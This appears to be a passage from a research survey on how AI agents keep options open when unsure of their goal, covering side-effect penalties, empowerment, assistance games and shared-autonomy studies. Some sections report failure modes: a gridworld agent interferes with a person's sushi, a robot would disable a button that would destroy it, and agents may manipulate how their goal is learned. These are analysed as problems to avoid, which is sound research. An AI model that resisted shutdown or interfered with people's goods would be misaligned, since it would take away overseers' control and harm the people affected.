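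The agent's behavior also depends heavily on the uniform prior. A full description of the world includes whether each vase is whole, so any given vase is intact in half of all states. Breaking it puts half of the possible goals out of reach, whether the vase is valuable or worthless. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning a better distribution of future tasks from human feedback, but did not try this.

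### Why a return to the start is not enough

An older and simpler method rewards the agent for being able to get back to its starting state. This is the future-task reward with only one possible future goal, the start. It works as long as the task can be done reversibly. If the task requires an irreversible step, the agent loses the reward whatever it does, so the reward gives it no reason to be careful after that. For example, an agent that has to break an egg loses no more reward if it also sets the kitchen on fire.

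Krakovna and colleagues tested this in small gridworlds. In Vase, the shortest path to the goal runs into a vase. In Box, a box blocks the way, and the agent can either push it down into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. Even the push to the right is strictly irreversible, because the agent can move the box back but then stands on a different side of it than at the start. The last two worlds are versions of the puzzle game Sokoban, with two or three coins to collect and as many boxes in the way. Coins disappear when the agent picks them up, so no agent that does its task can restore the starting state.

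| Auxiliary reward | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact values | 0 | 0 | 0 | too large to compute |
| Future tasks, learned values | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The numbers are side effects per episode, averaged over the last 1,000 episodes of training. The reversibility reward helped only in Vase. The future-task reward with exact values removed every side effect in the three worlds where the researchers could compute it. It did so because some future goals involve moving a box, and the agent can't reach those goals once the box is in a corner.

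The exact method ran out of memory in the three-coin world, so the agent instead used a small neural network that takes a goal as input and estimates a state's value for that goal. With these estimates, the agent caused about one side effect per episode in the largest world, compared with three for the plain agent. A real environment has far too many states for exact values, so the bottom row better indicates how the method would perform there.

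### The agent that takes the sushi

In a fifth world, Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The plain agent ignores the belt and walks to its goal. The agent with the exact future-task reward takes a longer path in every episode to move the dish off the belt, because any future goal involving the dish becomes impossible once it is eaten.

Krakovna and colleagues call this an *interference incentive*, a reason to depart from the default course of events for some purpose other than the current task. In their smallest example, the world has two states and by default moves permanently from the first to the second, but the agent can hold it in the first. Doing so keeps both states reachable and earns more auxiliary reward unless the second state is at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as the first to be the next goal. When γ is 0.99, that threshold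 is 100 times.

The person's lunch is not the agent's to keep in reserve, but the agent's uncertainty about its own next goal gives it no reason to respect that. If its next task might involve that dish, its reasoning about options correctly favors taking it, just as it favored waiting at the hub.

The repair compares the agent with an imaginary twin that follows a *baseline policy*, a default course of action such as doing nothing. At each step, the method asks how long the agent would need to reach a future goal from where it is, and how long the twin would need from where it would have been by then. The agent receives the reward for that goal only when both have arrived. In a deterministic world, if the agent needs *n* steps and the twin *n*′, the goal is worth

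$$\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}$$

The larger of the two numbers is at least *n*′, so no goal is worth more to the agent than γ to the power *n*′, which is what it would get by following the default. Interference therefore cannot raise the auxiliary reward above the default level. If the person would have eaten the dish if the agent had not interfered, goals that involve the dish earn nothing. With this change, the exact agent left the sushi alone, and interference by the agent with learned values fell from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. Side effects in the other worlds stayed the same.

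The proof needs a deterministic world. If trips take a random number of steps, drawn independently for the agent and its twin, the agent can gain by leaving the default. Suppose the trip from the default state takes one or two steps with equal probability, and γ is 0.9. Following the default earns 0.833 on average, because the reward depends on the slower of the two. Moving to a place from which the trip always takes one step earns 0.855. Krakovna and colleagues raise a further problem with chance events. If a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, the agent should let that happen when it would have happened anyway, and avoid breaking the vase itself the rest of the time. To do this, the agent must know whether the visitor would have knocked over the vase this time, which is hard outside a simulator.

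The twin's starting time also matters. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. If the twin restarts from the current state at every step, a broken vase becomes the default once the door is open, so the agent has no reason to close it. If the twin has instead done nothing since the beginning, its vase is whole, so the agent closes the door. But this second version can also lead an agent to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls might collect the reward and then put the vase back, to match what would have happened if it had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues' remedy is to reward the state in which the vase is safe, instead of the act of lifting it.

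### Whose options?

The baseline stops the agent from taking other people's options for itself, but the goals in the average are still ones the agent would pursue with its own abilities. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point about both the future-task reward and attainable utility preservation. A robot that can wash dishes loses almost nothing by leaving a dirty bowl on the counter, but a cook who can't wash it may lose a lot.

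In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) replace the agent's own future value with the expected value for whoever acts next. In one gridworld, two agents need the same key to make a box. An agent that ignores the other leaves with the key and scores −24, while the other agent scores −123. If it gives the other agent's reward a weight of just over 1/90, it takes one more step to return the key, and the scores become −25 and −33. With a weight above 1, it lets the other agent go first.

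Because this reward arrives when the first agent finishes, an agent that expects others to do badly afterwards can put off the penalty by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if every step has a negative reward and there is no discounting. They also show that what counts as considerate depends on how other agents' interests are combined. In a world where several agents want to play with one doll, an agent that maximizes the average outcome puts the doll near most of them, while one that maximizes the worst outcome puts it nearer the farthest agent. An agent that is penalized for harm but not rewarded for improvements leaves the doll where it was.

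### Empowerment with a floor on return

An agent could also protect its options without any list of future goals. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, keep the usual definition of empowerment but allow only distributions over action sequences that serve the current task well enough:

$$\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_h)} I(A_1,\dots,A_h;\,S_h\mid s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,A_1,\dots,A_h)\big]\ge \bar Q_s$$

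*Q* is the expected return from carrying out the *h* actions and then acting optimally for the current goal, and Q̄ₛ is the floor in state *s*. In practice, a single chosen number μ, the weight on return relative to bits, determines the floor in each state. With μ at 0 the agent maximizes ordinary empowerment, and with a very large μ it takes the best route to its goal.

In a nine-by-nine grid, the agent loses 1 in return with every step until it reaches the goal, and one move in five goes astray. With no effective floor, two-step empowerment averages 1.93 bits over the grid, and the action sequences that produce it return an average of 1.78 less than optimal behavior. Both numbers fall toward zero as the floor rises. At a μ of 128, only four cells keep appreciable empowerment, about 0.4 bits, because several two-step sequences from them are almost equally good. In a larger maze, empowerment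 under the floor also falls as the agent nears its goal, because fewer ways of getting there remain.

Between the extremes, the agent may not reach the goal at all. In one grid, the short route to the goal leads through a narrow tunnel, where the agent has few options. With μ at 0.03, the agent stops at the entrance. At 0.04 it stops one cell inside, and at 0.17 it goes through. Catenacci Volpi and Polani interpret these stops as the agent not fully committing to the goal, in case a new one appears elsewhere.

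That interpretation is generous. Every step has a reward of −1, so the return of an agent that stands at the tunnel forever falls without limit. The floor does not prevent this, because *Q* assumes that the agent will act optimally after the few steps in question. Stopping therefore looks like a short delay at every decision, and the agent can keep stopping forever. An agent that expected a new goal would weigh how likely the goal was to arrive and when, but μ represents neither.

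Another experiment offers the agent two goals, either of which will do. The route to the first crosses a cell with a slightly higher cost, and the route to the second crosses cells where noise often diverts the agent's moves. At a μ of 10.2 the agent takes the noisy route, which gives the better return, and at 6.7 it takes the higher-cost route to keep control. In both cases it walks up the middle of the grid and turns off only where it must. It knows both goals from the start and learns nothing on the way, so the late turn comes from the value the method places on options and isn't evidence that the agent expects information.

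### The goal-switch test

They come closest to testing the value of empowerment for an unknown next task in a grid of 18 by 18 cells, again with a tunnel on the shortest route. The optimal agent enters the tunnel, while the empowered one, with μ at 0.03, takes a longer way through open space. After 5, 6, 7 or 8 steps the goal jumps to a random cell, and each agent heads there using its own method. Over 10,000 simulated runs, counting only the return after the switch, the empowered agent did no worse than the optimal one and perhaps slightly better.

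Leaving out the earlier steps is fair, since both agents get a penalty of 1 per step until one of them arrives. But the goal moves in every run, and if it had stayed put, the longer, open route would only have added steps. If that route saves half a step on average when the goal moves but adds four when it doesn't, it is worth taking only when the chance of a move is above 89 percent.

The saving is small partly because the agent can undo every move, so a bad position adds only the steps needed to leave it. The new goal may also be in any direction, and a position that is worse for some goals is better for others. Even on the five-cell line, the average distance to a random goal differs by only 0.8 steps between the best and worst cells. The empowered agent also keeps taking extra steps for empowerment once the goal has changed, when it has no further change to prepare for. A test in which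 it took the shortest path after the switch would isolate the value of its position.

The gain should be much larger when the agent's choices have effects that are hard to undo, another task is certain to follow, and there are many later tasks, so that one precaution helps repeatedly.

### Robots that get one task after another

*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) proposed that a household robot should minimize the cost of its current task plus the expected cost of the next one, weighting each possible next task by its probability. In a simulation from *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (Talukder, Arnob and Stein, 2024), a robot asked to serve water may clean and fill a jar instead of using the nearest cup, because the next request could well be to clean the jar.

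They compared this planner with one that considers only the current task, on 500 sequences of tasks with no reset between tasks. Anticipation cut the cost by 5.4 percent in homes, where the tasks were moving objects, and by 31.5 percent in a restaurant, where they were cooking, washing and serving. One would expect a larger reduction in the restaurant, since a robot can easily move an apple again, while a dirty pan or an empty jar holds up the next task.

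Letting the robot prepare the house before its first task raised the saving in homes to 40.6 percent. The planner looks only one task ahead, so it will not take a precaution that requires more effort than the expected saving on the next task, even if the precaution would help with all twenty. That probably explains much of the difference between 5.4 and 40.6 percent, although the preparation rule also leaves out the effort of rearranging.

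In *Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026), several robots share a building, and each considers the others' next tasks as well as its own. In a restaurant with a cook, a cleaner and a server, this reduced cost by 20.5 percent compared with planning one task at a time, and by 6.7 percent compared with robots that anticipated only their own tasks. For a single robot, anticipation reduced cost by 1 percent for the cleaner and up to 10.5 percent for the cook.

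The experiment also varied the time penalty for a bad end state. A robot that finds something it can't deal with, such as a dirty pan that only the cleaner can wash, has to ask for help. Considerate planning saved about 10 percent when asking for help added no time, and 22 percent when each request added 300 seconds. The planners were given the true probabilities of future tasks, which most agents can't expect to have, and all the robots were simulated.

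### Coding agents that inherit their own work

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents in a setting where the next task is harder to predict. Each agent received a first specification, such as a tool that searches Python files for text patterns, and then a series of extensions it could not see in advance, such as support for other languages. Each agent had to build on its own earlier code. The best of 15 models, GPT-5.5, passed all tests at 14.8 percent of the checkpoints. The share of checkpoints where agents passed the core tests fell from 64.6 percent at the start to 35.5 percent at the end. In 77 percent of runs, complexity became more concentrated in a few large functions.

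The agents may have closed off their options with early design choices, but later checkpoints may also be harder, and a mistake in the present task carries over even if the design is flexible. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated these causes by running the same later task twice, once from the human developers' code and once from the agent's own. Over 1,996 such pairs, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code. The gap was 14.0 points when all earlier tests also had to pass.

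Nearly all of this loss came from earlier tasks the agents had left unfinished. Two thirds of the starting points built from agents' own code already failed earlier tests. Where that code passed them and the next task was not already done, agents did as well starting from it as from the developers' code, with a difference of 2.7 points in favor of the agents' code and a confidence interval from −0.5 to 6.1. Sequences of three small changes may be too short to expose a bad design, so this evidence doesn't rule out the slower decline that Orlanski and colleagues describe.

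Preparing for unknown users seems to be a separate weakness. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) asked agents to write full-featured libraries for other agents to use. Many implemented only the core functions that the specification named, although they knew that other tasks would follow and had been asked to provide for them. In one case, 24 of 33 libraries did not easily support shortened names for command options, and those 24 scored 16.7 points lower than the others on problems that needed this.

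*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an agent could have foreseen the next task by classifying 147 groups of requirements that users added later in a project. Only 42 followed a direction that earlier requests supported, and an agent could have built only 16 of those early without much risk of getting the details wrong. For the great majority of the 147, the most an agent could do in advance was keep what already worked intact and the code easy to change. Even preserving what worked was difficult, since 11.4 percent of requirements that had passed their checks failed a later one.

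## Inferring the goal while acting

A restaurant robot can do little to find out its next order sooner, but many agents can gather evidence about their goal while they act, or give up some reward to get it. Whether such an agent should keep many goals within reach depends on where the evidence comes from.

### Four ways of finding out

The delayed-specification theorem covers the case where the agent waits to be told its goal. The hub's advantage is clearest in this case, because the agent can't affect the message and can only be in a good position when it arrives.

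Watching a person gives weaker evidence than a message. Suppose the agent in the room-and-hub world gets no message after its first step but sees a person glance toward one of the goals, and such glances point to the right goal 80 percent of the time. If the two goals were equally likely at first, the hub is worth 0.8 × 0.729, or 0.583, compared with 0.405 for the room. The hub is better whenever the clue is right more than about 56 percent of the time, so even weak evidence can justify keeping both goals reachable.

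However, the agent should leave the hub after one glance, when it is 80 percent sure of its goal. Waiting until two glances point the same way would raise its chance of being right to nearly 90 percent, but the delay would slightly outweigh the benefit of the extra accuracy.

An agent can also ask what its goal is, as a language model does when it asks its user a clarifying question. With an immediate, truthful answer at the start, the agent could take the shortest path to either goal and earn 0.77 on average. The answer is worth up to 0.365 if the agent would otherwise never learn its goal, but only 0.041 if it would be told after the first step anyway. Asking and staying flexible therefore substitute for each other, so an agent that can easily ask has less need for a central position such as the hub.

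Asking for help matters most just before a step the agent can't undo. Most learning algorithms with performance guarantees assume that every error is recoverable. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) drop that assumption in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*. They prove that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe by asking for help in their setting also earns high reward, with an average shortfall per step that shrinks toward zero.

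A searching agent has to move to get information, unlike one waiting for a message. Suppose it starts in cell 7 of the eleven-cell grid, between the doorway and the dead end, and is looking for keys that are equally likely to be in any cell. It can see only the cell it is in. With γ at 0.9, it should sweep the whole grid, which earns 0.61 on average. Going to the middle of the room and staying there, as the waiting agent would, earns only 0.25 because the searcher looks in just three cells. One of the best routes follows the walls of the room, reaches the middle cell only at the tenth step, and ends in the dead end.

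The order in which the searcher should check the cells depends on the probabilities. If there is more than about a 14 percent chance that the keys are in the dead end, and the other cells are equally likely, it should look in the dead end first, even though no other cell offers fewer options. The lookout beyond the hub is a similar case.

### The assistance game

Most research on inferring a goal concerns machines that help people. In an assistance game, the person knows the reward function, the machine doesn't, and both receive the same reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines the game as a two-player Markov decision process with a set of possible goals, a reward function for each, and a prior over the goals that both players know.

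The robot updates its belief about the goal by Bayes' rule after every action it sees the person take. This belief summarizes everything in the history that is relevant to the goal. In the paper's example, the robot and the person build a shape out of blocks, and the person has one of two target shapes in mind. In most unfinished shapes, the next block can go at the side or on top, so where the person puts it is evidence about the target.

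According to Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, an assistant in such a game has to balance earning reward now, learning about the reward function, and preserving its ability to pursue the true reward once it knows more. An exact solution would weigh all three correctly, but computing one is intractable except in small problems, because it has to specify the right action for every possible belief as well as every state.

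*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scales up assistance games by planning with simulation. To score a step, its planner averages rewards over the possible goals. It weights the goals by the assistant's belief before the step when averaging the assistant's reward, and by the belief after the step when averaging the person's reward. This is because the person's action depends on the goal and so provides evidence about it, while the assistant's action depends only on what the assistant already knew. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games played repeatedly by the same two players.

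### Hindsight optimization

A widely used shortcut comes from robotics. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) considers a person who steers a robot arm with joysticks toward one of several objects. The robot doesn't know which object the person wants, but it can add movements of its own. The robot's method has four steps.

1. For each goal, the robot has a model of how a person with that goal would steer. The model makes a sequence of inputs exponentially less likely the more it costs.
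2. After each input, the robot multiplies the probability of every goal by the probability that a person with that goal would have given that input, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
3. For each goal separately, it works out the cost-to-go of each possible movement, which is the cost of making that movement and then acting as well as possible for that goal.
4. It averages these costs over its belief and moves in the direction that lowers the average most.

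If *b*(*g*) is the probability of goal *g*, *x* the position of the arm, *u* the person's input and *a* the robot's action, the average in the last step is

$$Q(b,a,u)=\sum_{g} b(g)\,Q_g(x,a,u)$$

Suppose a person wants one of two objects, one on the left and one on the right, and pushing the joystick toward the wanted object has a reward two units higher than pushing away from it. Under the model, the person pushes toward it 88 percent of the time. If the robot starts at even odds, one push to the left makes it 88 percent sure that the person wants the left-hand object, and a second makes it 98 percent sure.

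In their experiment, every moment spent far from an object carries the same penalty, so each object attracts the arm with a strength proportional to its probability. When two equally likely objects are on opposite sides, the attractions cancel and the robot gives no help. If both are ahead, 30 degrees to either side, only the sideways parts cancel, and the arm moves forward with 87 percent of the strength it would have if the goal were known.

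Hindsight optimization, also called QMDP, chooses actions as if all uncertainty about the goal would end at the next step. The robot therefore values flexibility, because a position from which some likely goal is hard to reach raises the average cost. In the room-and-hub world, at even odds, the agent goes to the hub.

But an agent that always expects to know its goal in a moment never gives anything up to learn it. Like an agent that only moves toward high POWER, it would never go from the hub to the lookout. If no message ever came, it would wait at the hub forever, because at every step it would value waiting at 0.729 and either corridor at only 0.405. The agent that stopped in front of a tunnel in the goal-directed empowerment experiments failed in much the same way, because it assumed it would act well after the next few steps.

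Javdani and his co-authors chose the shortcut because their setting avoids both problems. The user continually supplies inputs, so the robot gets information without having to seek it. They also expected users to be frustrated by a robot that kept consulting them, and the method never works against the user to learn something.

### What users thought of it

Ten people with experience in robotics, none of whom had used the system before, tested the method. Each person used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with hindsight optimization and once with an older method. Half of them started with each method. The older method predicts the single most likely goal and blends the person's input with movement toward it. It gives more help as the robot's hand gets closer to that object, and none beyond a set distance.

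With hindsight optimization, people finished faster (*p* = 0.006) and gave less input (*p* = 0.021). The advantage was largest in the trials that took longest with the older method.

Participants did not like the new method better. Asked on a seven-point scale whether they would like to use each system, they gave the older method an average of 4.9 and the new one 4.1. In a direct comparison, with 1 for the older method and 7 for the new one, the average was 2.9. Neither difference was statistically significant, and ten participants are too few to tell much, but both results go against the researchers' prediction. Participants also felt more in control with the older method. One said of the new one, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of it's own".

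The participants who preferred hindsight optimization had changed how they steered. They let the robot control most of the movement and corrected it only where the objects lay in different directions. One of them never gave input along one axis, because the robot always moved toward all three objects on that axis by itself. Those who preferred the older method often steered against the robot.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the work, tested a harder task than picking up objects. People had to spear a particular bite of food with a fork on a robot arm. The predict-first method took 29.4 seconds on average to predict the goal confidently enough to start helping, and it helped during only 31 percent of the task. Hindsight optimization turned the fork and moved it toward all the bites from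 the start, which users named as the most helpful part. Users preferred hindsight optimization for this task but had no clear preference for picking up objects.

The same paper had a robot work beside a person who was wrapping gifts. People spent less time idle and collided with the robot less often, but the results for total time were mixed. A robot that predicted the goal before acting could use a better motion planner once it was sure of the goal, and finish faster.

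### Doing the shared work first

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Rohin Shah and co-authors, 2020) argues that an assistant that learns the reward function while it acts can do the work that all the likely goals have in common and postpone the rest. A machine that learns the reward function first and then acts on it has to settle every question in advance. In the paper's example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is away and can't say which filling she wants. It can make the crust right away and ask about the filling when she returns.

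Making the crust is a better use of the robot's time than waiting at a hub. Suppose the crust takes three steps, the filling takes two, and the person comes back after three. A robot that starts the crust immediately finishes at step five, and one that waits for full instructions finishes at step eight. With γ at 0.9, the pie is worth 0.59 in the first case and 0.43 in the second. The robot may also never need to ask some questions. Krasheninnikov and his co-authors remark that nobody would want a household robot that had to learn how to paint the walls before it could bake a cake.

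Starting on the pie crust also commits the assistant, because it uses up the flour. This is the right action if the person certainly wants a pie, but not if she may want pasta. An assistant can therefore preserve its options only relative to a list of goals, and it has to decide how long that list should be.

### Conflicting evidence

Krasheninnikov and his co-authors studied this problem when two sources of evidence disagree. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. One learning method might confidently infer that she wants toast, and another that she wants cake. Multiplying the two likelihoods by Bayes' rule doesn't help, because at least one method relies on a wrong model of Alice, and every candidate reward function then gets a very low probability from one source or the other. The researchers propose a broader belief over reward functions,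 with the agent keeping open the options that this belief covers.

To act on such a belief, they modified attainable utility preservation to penalize only losses of ability, not gains. Their version also applies the penalty when the agent picks its next action rather than while it plans, so the agent can start a plan that includes an irreversible step and stop just before that step.

A small example shows how this makes an agent wait. The agent has dough that can become either a cake or a piece of toast, and Alice is equally likely to want either. The dish she wants is worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.98, as in their experiments. Baking a cake now is worth 0.5 on average, but it rules out toast, which would be worth 0.98 half the time. With a penalty weight of 1, that loss subtracts 0.49, so baking scores 0.01. Doing nothing for a step scores 0.49, so the agent waits.

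One test of this idea used a small gridworld kitchen, where the agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, all irreversibly. The test combined pairs of reward functions by seven methods and recorded the agent's behavior.

In one test, the first reward function gave 3 for cake and 1 for pasta, and the second gave 3 for toast and 1 for pasta. Some methods also included mixtures that took each food's reward from either function. One such mixture gives 0 for both cake and toast, so only pasta is worth making. Agents using the methods that included mixtures kept the flour, and the other agents made dough.

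The researchers regard each behavior as correct under its own assumption. If the sources may be wrong in several places, the agent should keep the flour. If both sources are roughly right about what is worth cooking, neither would lead to pasta, so the agent should make dough. The agent cannot tell from the kitchen which assumption to make. An assistant that trusts its evidence more can get more done, but it also loses more if the evidence is wrong.

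In another test, one source rewarded only toast, and the other gave a smaller reward only for cake. The best agent would make dough and stop, but with many of the methods the agent followed the larger reward and made toast. This happened least often with the researchers' own methods, which simulate the behavior each reward function would lead to and mix those behaviors, so that the size of the rewards matters less. However, these agents sometimes did nothing. The experiments check where an agent stops, but no agent received an answer after stopping, so they don't measure how much the pause was worth.

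### Leaving the goal to the other person

Instead of inferring a person's goal, an assistant can make it easier for her to reach whatever goal she has. *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) adds the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward, so the assistant protects her options rather than its own.

Du and colleagues first tested their assistant in a gridworld where heavy blocks surround a simulated person, who walks straight toward her goal whenever she can. The assistant can move blocks but can't see the goal. They compared it with assistants that infer the goal from the person's moves, using a list of candidates that contained either two cells or every cell. Each condition had 100 trials, and a trial failed if the person had not reached her goal after 1,000 steps. The reported numbers of steps are averages over the successful trials.

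| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the center |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.9 steps |
| Infers it, short list with the true goal | 100%, 4.4 steps | 100%, 2.6 steps |
| Infers it, short list without the true goal | 92%, 4.5 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers it, long list | 90%, 4.4 steps | 50%, 2.3 steps |
| Maximizes the person's empowerment | 100%, 5.2 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

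Inferring the goal worked best when the list of candidate goals was short and correct. When the list was long or wrong, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no more evidence, so it never corrected its mistake. The assistant that maximized her empowerment never got stuck in this way, but its detours took up to about two extra steps.

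In a second test, twenty human participants played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player uses thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. A computer copilot could override the player's inputs and see the player's last 20 actions, but not the landing site. With a copilot that had learned only from landings and crashes, the players succeeded 17 percent of the time. They succeeded 33 percent of the time when the copilot's reward also included a rough stand-in for empowerment, which was the spread of the positions the lander reached in ten random continuations.

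The players said this copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control higher, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. The gain came mostly from stability, since a slow, upright lander is easy to steer anywhere. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot hovered and kept the player from landing. Staying in the air always gives higher empowerment, because landing ends the player's choices.

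### Does empowering people raise their reward?

The lower bound on average reward in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* is a partial guarantee. Let *J* be the person's average reward over the goals she might have, 𝓔 her effective empowerment, added up over time with a discount, and β a measure of how reliably she picks better actions. For a discount factor close enough to 1, the theorem states

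$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

so *J* is at least (*e*/β)√𝓔, where *e* is about 2.72. Four times as much empowerment doubles the guaranteed reward. The guarantee gets weaker as β grows, so for a given amount of empowerment it promises least to the people who choose best.

The theorem also assumes that the person's possible reward functions are spread evenly over all the states of the world, and that some combination of the two players' behavior gives every state a positive chance of being reached. The first assumption excludes most real cases, in which a person wants one of a few things. In the kitchen, a person who is certain to want either cake or toast gains nothing from being able to make pasta, but the extra choice still raises her empowerment.

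Because computing empowerment exactly is slow, the researchers trained neural networks to estimate it. They tested the resulting assistant in Du and colleagues' gridworld with up to ten blocks, and in the cooking game Overcooked with a simulated partner that imitated human players.

| Overcooked kitchen | New empowerment method | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
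| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored highest in all three kitchens. But the assistant that inferred rewards did no better than a random one in Coordination Ring and much worse in Cramped Room, so the comparison can't show that empowerment beats good reward inference. The researchers did not test the method with people.

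They also point out that some goals reduce a person's options. A family with a child can travel to fewer places on vacation, but nobody would want an assistant that discouraged people from having children.

### Power over possible goals

Two papers by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham take the same approach without the information theory. In both, the robot has a long list of goals that people might have and a model of how a person with each goal would behave. It tries to keep many of those goals attainable, without forming beliefs about which ones people actually have. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the person plans as though the robot will do the worst thing it has not ruled out, so the robot can raise her power by making promises, for example by labeling its buttons correctly.

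*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* works out what such a robot would do in several simple situations. One concerns how many options to offer. People choose less reliably from longer menus, so the robot offers roughly

$$k\approx\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

of them, where β again measures how reliably the person chooses and ζ is the exponent that favors reliable outcomes. With ζ at 2, this gives 6 options when β is 2 and 19 when β is 3. A robot that maximized empowerment in the original sense would offer as many as it could.

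Delay can also help when an order is irreversible. Suppose a person wants the robot to do either A or B, says the wrong one 10 percent of the time, and has a discount factor of 0.99. If the robot obeys the first order, she gets what she wants with a discounted probability of 0.89. If it asks for one confirmation and starts over when she contradicts herself, the figure is 0.96. A second confirmation does not improve on this, so the robot delays the irreversible step only until she has confirmed her order once.

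These results are propositions about toy models, and the paper includes no experiments. It also suggests an approach between empowerment and assistance games, in which the robot weights each possible goal and updates the weights as it watches the person. If the weights are equal and never change, the robot preserves options in general. The faster it updates them in response to evidence, the more it behaves like an ordinary assistant.

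### When to infer and when to preserve

Du and colleagues' gridworld results give a rough estimate of how often inference must succeed to be better than preserving options. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and every successful trial takes the average number of steps. When the person starts in the center, preserving her options is worth 0.60, while inference from the short, correct list is worth 0.76. At that speed, inference would have to succeed at least 79 percent of the time to be better, and with the long list it succeeded only half the time. When she starts in a corner, inference saves less than a step and would have to succeed 91 percent of the time. With the long list, it succeeded 90 percent of the time.

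Inferring the goal works better when the list of candidate goals is short and contains the true one, the person keeps giving evidence, and the assistant can correct a wrong guess. Preserving options works better when a wrong guess stops the evidence or can't be undone. An assistant can use both approaches in the same task. Du and colleagues note that the inferring assistant would have succeeded if it had moved the block away whenever the person stood still beside it.

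### Resisting the answer, or settling too early

An agent judged by the true reward, as in the delayed-specification game, has no incentive to resist having its goal settled. This answers the objection that agents built with uncertain goals may come to value the uncertainty. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, applies this reasoning to a robot that can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide. Suppose the action is worth 1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Letting the person decide is worth 0.6 if she always decides correctly, and it remains the best choice as long as she errs less than 40 percent of the time.

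The objection does apply to an agent that is rewarded for having options. An empowerment maximizer has no reason to leave the hub when it learns its goal, and the copilot that hovered would not let its player land. Heitzig and Potham's robot would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that would destroy it, because people would then permanently lose its help. An agent that values options only as a means to its goal does not have this problem.

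An agent may also try to influence what it learns about its goal, like the child in an example from Armstrong and colleagues who chooses which parent to ask. The forum post *reward function learning the value function* compares safe learning to looking up what is right on a read-only list, and dangerous learning to using a list that the agent can edit. It adds that learning from human feedback is hard to make read-only. The assistance game avoids the problem by assuming that the person's goal is fixed before the game starts, so the robot can only discover it. This assumption fails where a machine can change what people want.

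The opposite failure is to settle on a goal too early. In the Off-Switch Game, a robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by consulting the person, and if she sometimes errs, it does better to ignore her. This is harmless if the certainty is justified. But suppose the joystick user above pushes the right way only 70 percent of the time, while the robot assumes 88 percent. After two pushes in the same direction, the robot is 98 percent sure of the goal when it should be only 84 percent sure, so if it required 90 percent before entering a one-way room, it would enter too soon.

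Robots can cause this kind of overconfidence themselves. Javdani's robot updates its estimate of the goal using only the user's inputs, because if it also counted its own movements as evidence, each movement toward an object would make it surer that the user wanted that object. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model a person who does not yet know what she wants and learns by trying things. An assistant that took her first choices as settled preferences would misread her. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), the assistant infers a person's biases together with her reward function and offers advice instead of acting in her place, so she can reject a wrong guess before it has any effect.

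## Reasons to keep options open when the goal is known

An agent that heads for the middle ground may already know its goal, even if an observer can't tell what it is. The agent may expect random pushes along the way, or find that acting on what it knows takes effort. Either can make it look as if it doesn't yet know its goal.

### Most reward functions favor the larger set of options

Suppose an agent faces two doors. The first leads to A, an end state where the agent stays for good. The second leads to a landing, from which the agent can go one step farther to B, C or D, which are also end states. Each end state has an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1, and there are no other rewards. An agent that knows all four rewards and does not discount later rewards goes to the largest. A has the largest reward one time in four, so the second door is best for three quarters of reward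 functions.

An observer who doesn't know the rewards should therefore give three-to-one odds that an agent will take the second door. But none of these agents is keeping its options open. Each walks straight to its own end state without stopping on the landing, and an agent going to C would do the same if B and D didn't exist.

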